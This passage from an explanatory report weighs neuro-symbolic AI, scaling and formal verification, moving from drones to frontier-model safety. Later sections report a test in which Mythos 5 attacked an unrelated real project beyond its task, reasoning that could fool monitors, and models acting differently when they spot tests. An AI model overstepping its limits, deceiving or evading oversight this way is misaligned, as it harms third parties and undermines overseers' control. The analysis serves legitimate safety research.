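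LeCun's objection is therefore wrong as a claim of impossibility, but the difficulty is real. These methods need extra computation and may still learn the wrong meanings through reasoning shortcuts. Marra and colleagues report training at scale in protein design, with several thousand interacting amino acids, but that is a much narrower problem than training a frontier model.

### Did scaling stall?

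In 2022, DARPA called the trend toward ever larger models "not sustainable" because of the data and computation they needed. The same year, Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He later told Leah Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that more data was not solving the core problems and that the big companies' training runs were falling short of expectations. In July 2024, Marcus wrote that the approach had reached a plateau, and he expected the generative AI bubble to begin to burst within 12 months.

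Progress in mathematics contradicts the idea of a technical plateau. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems compiled by the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model's strongest version scored 50% on the main set and 38% on the hardest tier. By September 2026, models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% for the end of the year.

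The scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June the organization corrected 123 of the 290 problems then in the main set, so some of the rise may come from better questions. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has access to many of the solutions. This access did not give GPT-5.4 a clear advantage. On the main set, it scored 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest, but on the hardest tier it did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen.

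Whether this progress vindicates "scaling" depends on what the word means. Since 2024, developers have used much of their computing power for reinforcement learning with checkable answers and for letting models reason longer, as well as for training larger models. This fits Sutton's argument for search and learning. It is also compatible with Marcus's narrower claim that more data alone would not be enough, but the progress contradicts his claim that language models had reached a plateau.

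Marcus's financial forecast came at least a year too early. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) concedes that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. He now sees the bubble popping, and points to six-month falls in the share prices of the chipmaker Nvidia (29%) and the cloud company CoreWeave (54%). These falls are evidence about AI's returns to investors, not its capabilities. DARPA was partly right about costs. Marcus cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models cost $10 billion to develop, but companies have so far been willing to pay.

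DARPA's narrower claim, that military uses are "data- and compute-starved", has held up better. Building a larger data center does not increase the computing power on board a drone or supply video of a city where the drone has never flown.

A robot experiment at Tufts University, which Marcus describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, suggests how symbols can help here. The robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces in the right order. With three blocks, a system that combined neural networks with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models always failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. As Marcus acknowledges, the hybrid was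 built for this task, and the Tower of Hanoi has simple, exact rules, unlike a city street.

Users with little data can also benefit from models that others have trained at scale. The Monash team's search drone relied on a language model to write its perception programs, so it benefited from a training run that no drone project could have afforded. The remaining difficulty is fitting such a model on board or keeping a connection to it that an enemy cannot jam.

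### Who gets the credit?

In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both are neuro-symbolic. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and a symbolic engine works out what follows. If the engine cannot reach the desired conclusion, the language model suggests another addition. AlphaProof relies on Lean, as described earlier. Marcus welcomed the result as evidence that neural networks and symbols combine well, but noted that people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematics.

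A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without a proof checker. This is good evidence for the critics, because the newer systems did better without the symbolic component that had seemed essential. But the comparison is not controlled, because the problems and the underlying models had also changed, and proof checkers may have helped with training. Marra and colleagues note that developers of frontier models already use symbolic tools both in training and in operation.

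In 2026, neural models moved from contest problems to research. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. The nearly 400 other papers without Lean code suggest that neural models can do a lot of mathematics in prose, but the retractions show why a checker is useful.

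In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, which is too long for any person to check by hand. The neural models did much of the work to find the proof, but people can trust it because a symbolic program checked every step.

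In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that it will carry over to other fields. Alpöge guided the work for months. The models also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compares the proof to Kasparov's 1997 loss to a special-purpose machine, which changed little outside chess.

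The comparison is loose, because the 1997 machine only played chess, while Claude also writes software and answers general questions. But Sutton, who disagrees with Marcus about symbols, shares part of his doubt. He told Patel that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI had not explained the method behind its papers. Lean might have checked only finished proofs, or it might have guided the search throughout, so outsiders cannot tell how much the results depended on it.

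### What counts as neuro-symbolic?

Much of the argument over credit is about definitions. Marcus calls a system neuro-symbolic if explicit code does part of the neural network's work. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) that Anthropic accidentally included the tool's source code in a routine update in March 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, largely a set of if-then rules, and describes it as classical symbolic AI. In a post on X, he called Claude Code "absolute vindication" of his 2022 essay, in which he had said that deep learning would need symbolic supplements.

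Nearly all software contains if-then rules, however, so finding them in Claude Code doesn't show that they make it good. Marcus says the tool is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling, but he offers no test of the same code with an older model or of the same model with simpler code. Cai and colleagues made this kind of comparison by swapping the parts of their search drone one at a time.

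Critics say Marcus has stretched the term "neuro-symbolic". In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter argued that a code interpreter isn't part of the machine that learns, just as using Python doesn't make a person symbolic. Another accused Marcus of first claiming that language models are the wrong approach, then retreating to the much weaker claim that they benefit from tools. Belle and Marcus acknowledge in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true.

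DARPA's CLARA program also has a stricter standard than Marcus does, since Grosof considers reasoning tools added onto a model "insufficient". He wants rules built into the model itself, such as one against attacking a target too close to a school bus.

Neuro-symbolic AI has already succeeded by Marcus's definition, since most leading AI products can run code. Even FrontierMath scores would count as neuro-symbolic results, because Epoch AI lets models use Python with SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. But this success would offer little support for DARPA's approach, because companies achieved it by scaling language models and then giving them ordinary tools.

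If a system counts as neuro-symbolic only when symbols are part of the learned model, then Claude Code and the gold-medal Olympiad models are deep learning, and Lean is an external tool, like a calculator. By that definition, the recent successes favor Sutton's side. CLARA's goal remains untested either way, because a checked proof shows that a theorem is true but not that the model that found it will behave safely on its next task.

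Marcus himself does not think current hybrids are enough. In the interview summarized in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he says that general intelligence also requires better world models and better reasoning about time and space, which will take at least a decade. His record of predicting plateaus is a reason to treat that estimate with caution.

### Does reliability need symbols?

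Marcus's longest-standing complaint is that language models are unreliable. In his July 2024 essay, he argued that they have no inherent way to check their own predictions, so they will always make things up. Belle and Marcus give a symbolic remedy in which ChatGPT could send Wolfram Alpha a question about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, and Wolfram Alpha would look up the answer in structured data.

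AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

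All four are large language models. Their developers disclose too little about design and training to establish what causes the gap, so outsiders cannot rule out a symbolic contribution. Still, the gap suggests that language models can avoid frequent guessing. A low rate does not measure knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Nor does it guarantee anything about a particular answer, as a proof would.

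Driverless cars are a closer comparison to ANSR's drone. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). But on November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

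Waymo's system is mostly learned, but it gives both sides some support. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes learned models that interpret the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. A separate layer, something like a shield, then checks the path. The system also keeps explicit representations of objects and roads. A written rule against entering closed roads would have helped on the freeway only if the car had recognized the closure.

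### Assurance by counting

Waymo's record is an example of statistical assurance, which infers safety from a large number of trials without explaining how the system works. Suppose a drone has a probability p of failing on each flight, and the flights are independent. The probability that n flights all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough failure-free flights to bring this probability down to 5%:

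(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small.

Showing that fewer than one flight in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 flights without a failure. If one flight fails, the total rises to about 4,700.

The amount of testing needed grows quickly as disasters get rarer. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without one to show that its cars do better, slightly more than Waymo's total through June. Injury crashes are much more common, so Waymo can already make a meaningful comparison for those.

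The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble future use. Waymo can collect millions of miles in the cities it serves, although every software update makes the older miles less relevant, and a good average can hide poor performance in a rare situation such as a closed freeway. A military drone may have to fly over a city for the first time during a mission, so it cannot make 3,000 practice flights there, and an enemy may deliberately create conditions that the earlier trials did not include.

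Simulation can provide enough trials to estimate a failure rate, but it can't guarantee that those trials resemble real missions. ANSR's first evaluation generated more than 9,000 versions of its search missions. If a drone completed 9,000 of them without a collision, engineers could infer a collision rate below about one in 3,000, but only for that simulated suburb. A formal proof can cover every situation in its model without any trials. But for a drone over an unfamiliar city, the proof would still depend on learned perception, and engineers have no complete specification of what a person looks like to verify that perception against.

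## Whether assurance of narrow autonomous systems helps align frontier models

Engineers can prove only as much about a drone as they can model and specify, and both tasks are harder when the system is a frontier model. Some researchers think the same methods could still work with enough effort. Others expect the methods to contribute little beyond better software.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative evidence of safety, just as aircraft and nuclear power plants must pass rigorous certification. Their proposed guarantee has three parts:

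- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it fails.

ANSR's assured regions follow the same logic. In the earlier example of a drone flying near walls, the wind is part of the world model and the three-meter rule is the specification.

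Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model verified against the laws of physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | A complete description of what people want in every context |
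| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure |

Developers of frontier models rely mainly on testing, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider inadequate because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day after its release. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

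An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

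(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.0001, the guarantee for a 300-step drone flight holds with a probability of at least 97%. For an agent that takes 10,000 steps, this lower bound drops to 37%. Long tasks therefore need much more accurate world models.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, coauthor Max Tegmark goes further and proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. To show that proofs are feasible, he describes a method that extracts an algorithm from a neural network as Python code and then proves that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. The code can be proved correct because addition has an exact definition, which most tasks people give frontier models lack.

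### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the program's budget as £59 million. Its initial aims were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper". The gatekeeper, which is similar to a shield but much more ambitious, would verify the AI's output before anyone used it.

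ARIA has since narrowed the program. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), by the program's current director, explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA canceled an £18 million machine-learning project and moved the money to tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the program ends in late 2027.

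The change doesn't show that gatekeepers are technically impossible, since neither of the reasons Ammann gave for it was a failed experiment. But ARIA is now concentrating on verifying what AI produces, such as software and chip designs, which is more tractable than verifying how a frontier model will behave.

### The case that little carries over

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved that certain bugs would not make the program fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of a failed Mars mission to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

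Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a body of about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. He also points out that a proof about a chatbot is of little use to customers who cannot check that the company is running the model the proof describes.

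A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. They propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of forbidden sequences is far easier than predicting what any possible sequence would do to a human body, although the list doesn't protect against pathogens nobody thought to include.

Steve Omohundro, another coauthor of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, responded in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but argued that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. His priority is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, with software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. An untrusted AI could then submit a design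 together with a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design.

Another commenter in the discussion accepted that programmers can prove software does what they want, but proving that it poses no threat to anything else is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, so a complete specification would have to describe every system the program could reach. This is a serious problem for any agent with internet access.

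Dickson, Omohundro and Zac Hatfield-Dodds agree that verified software is valuable. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he is "broadly a fan" of using AI to develop it, but that it is no substitute for work on AI safety. The main disagreement is about harms that depend on human bodies, minds and societies.

### A drone and a general-purpose agent

ANSR's drone has one mission, a marked area and a small set of possible movements. A general-purpose agent might both repair software and negotiate contracts, and it chooses many of the intermediate steps itself. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) notes that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot list all its contexts in advance.

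They can, however, give the same model a narrower job. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, describe a language model that translates C programs into Rust. The original program largely supplies the specification, because the translation must do the same thing. How narrow a task is therefore depends on how people deploy a model as well as on what it can do.

Specifying harm is more difficult. The rule "stay 10 meters from obstacles" translates directly into a formula:

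‖p(t) − q‖ ≥ 10 for every time t and every point q on an obstacle.

Here p(t) is the drone's position at time t, and the bars mean distance. If the drone is at (3, 4) and the nearest point on a wall is at (12, 16), the distance is √(9² + 12²) = 15 meters, so the drone obeys the rule. If the drone moves to (7, 9), the distance falls to √(5² + 7²), or about 8.6 meters, which breaks the rule. Engineers can state exactly what counts as a failure without defining what a wall looks like, though the drone still has to detect the wall.

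"Do not deceive the user" has no agreed formal definition. Developers could forbid false statements, but that would rule out fiction and honest mistakes and still allow misleading truths. For example, an agent that ran ten software tests and saw two fail could report that eight had passed. Developers could instead require the agent to say only what it believes:

Says(s) → Believes(s) for every statement s.

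This rule is harder to check than the drone's, though it looks as exact. Sensors can measure a position, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that extracting beliefs from a neural network is difficult. The agent could also obey the rule and still leave out the two failed tests. A rule against causing false beliefs would cover the omission, but checking it would require a model of the user's mind.

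Substitutes that are easier to measure have a different weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that these can match people's judgments well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimizes for them. For example, an agent trained to score well on users' ratings of its honesty may learn to appear honest without being honest.

The environment is also easier to model for a drone than for an agent that gives advice. A cautious world model can allow for a pedestrian moving in any direction up to some maximum speed, and the drone can then stay clear of every place the pedestrian could reach. An equally cautious model for the advice-giving agent would have to allow for any reaction a person might have, so hardly any advice would be provably safe.

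The last difference is whether the system might work against its specification. A drone's flight controller can exploit a badly written rule, as the Pathfinder system did when it signaled its answers with a single dot, but such a controller typically doesn't know who is testing it or why. A frontier model may recognize a test and behave differently during it. Statistical assurance would then fail even after thousands of successful trials, because the trials would not represent normal use. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs partly because a proof covering all of the model's possible behavior would avoid this problem, but nobody has such a proof for a frontier model.

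### Would explicit rules fix misalignment?

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it attacked an unrelated software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

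During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

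With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample even with all 16. Six of the seven models tested, including some from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Because the models could apply the concept of harm correctly when questioned, a missing definition of harm cannot explain this gap. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they did not test this.

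The researchers also added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack. This clearly helped, reducing the attack rate from 100% to 12% (3 of 25 samples). But 12% is far too high a failure rate for a safety rule, and with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The model might obey more reliably if the rule came from the user or developer, as such instructions normally do.

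Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad reasoning. For example, it concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. This error resembles a reasoning shortcut, because a rule that protects real people fails if the model classifies a real person as simulated. Bad reasoning can also mislead monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident that Anthropic had analyzed earlier, in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

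The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but they suspect this was partly because it recognized a possible alignment test. Better results from newer models may therefore overstate how well they would behave in real use.

### Enforcing narrow rules

A shield is more dependable than a written instruction because it works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. UK AISI could have prevented the attack by blocking all connections outside the test network. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. Marra and colleagues point out that shields can check an agent's software actions as well as a robot's movements. A company could use one to stop an agent from deleting a particular database or making payments above a certain limit.

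These rules work because a program can recognize a violation. A coding agent may need to send changes to other people's projects, so its developers cannot block every outside connection. The shield would have to distinguish a malicious change from a useful one, and no formula covers every case. Developers could use another AI model to judge the changes, but that model could make mistakes, so the shield would no longer provide a proof.

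Even narrow rules can miss harm caused by a combination of permitted steps. Marra and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees about individual components extend to the whole system.

### Assurance cases and outside review

Developers of frontier models already publish something like an assurance case. In its risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's role was similar to that of ANSR's red team, which challenges other teams' assurance claims.

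METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

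A safety argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. A drone's assurance case also needs revision when the drone changes, but its engineers can check the new version against the same specification. Anthropic and METR have no formal specification of an aligned model, so they have to weigh many kinds of incomplete evidence. The review shows that independent reviewers can challenge the safety case for a frontier model, as they can for a narrow system, even where formal guarantees are unavailable.

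### Cheaper proofs

Well before ANSR, DARPA had shown that formal verification could protect real aircraft. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program ran from 2012 to 2016 and ended with demonstrations on a small drone and an autonomous helicopter. Albon (2025), in *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, reports that a team of hackers tried and failed to break into the helicopter. Military adoption has still been limited. One obstacle to wider use is the work needed for a proof, which Ammann notes has historically grown steeply with the size of the system.

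AI is removing much of that obstacle. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes how dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, a forecast that has held up well. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs. His doubts were about modeling the world and writing specifications, which a mathematical proof does little to address.

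The requirement "do not deceive the user" is hard to state exactly, even before anyone tries to prove that a system meets it. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, is hard only to prove. It can be stated exactly in one line, as the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

Proofs that take less work to produce are still useful for safety. They could remove security holes that an AI agent might exploit, including holes in the software that confines it. But Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then check with particular care. ARIA is funding research on tools that would flag hidden assumptions and unusual cases for them.

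### Government requirements

The US Defense Department is buying frontier models faster than it is setting safety requirements for them. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025. In May 2026, it reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI technology on classified networks. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand says the department is moving toward using powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place".

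In October 2026, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply mainly to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to describe their security practices, disclose who has access to their models' weights, and report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions nobody had requested. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

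The bill would give the department some of the evidence that an assurance case needs. A covered company might have to report an incident like the one at UK AISI. But reporting a failure is a much weaker requirement than showing in advance that a model meets a specification, and the bill's safety guidance would be voluntary.

SRI's project in DARPA's ANSR program builds on large pretrained models, and DARPA's CLARA program accepts large language models as components. Both programs aim to assure a system built around such a model for particular tasks, which leaves open how the model would behave outside those tasks.

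The department and its suppliers also disagree about what a model should be allowed to do. Vincent reports that the department's relationship with Anthropic broke down in early 2026, largely over the company's restrictions on using Claude for certain kinds of surveillance and warfare. Formal verification could show that a system obeys either side's rules, but not which side's rules it should follow.
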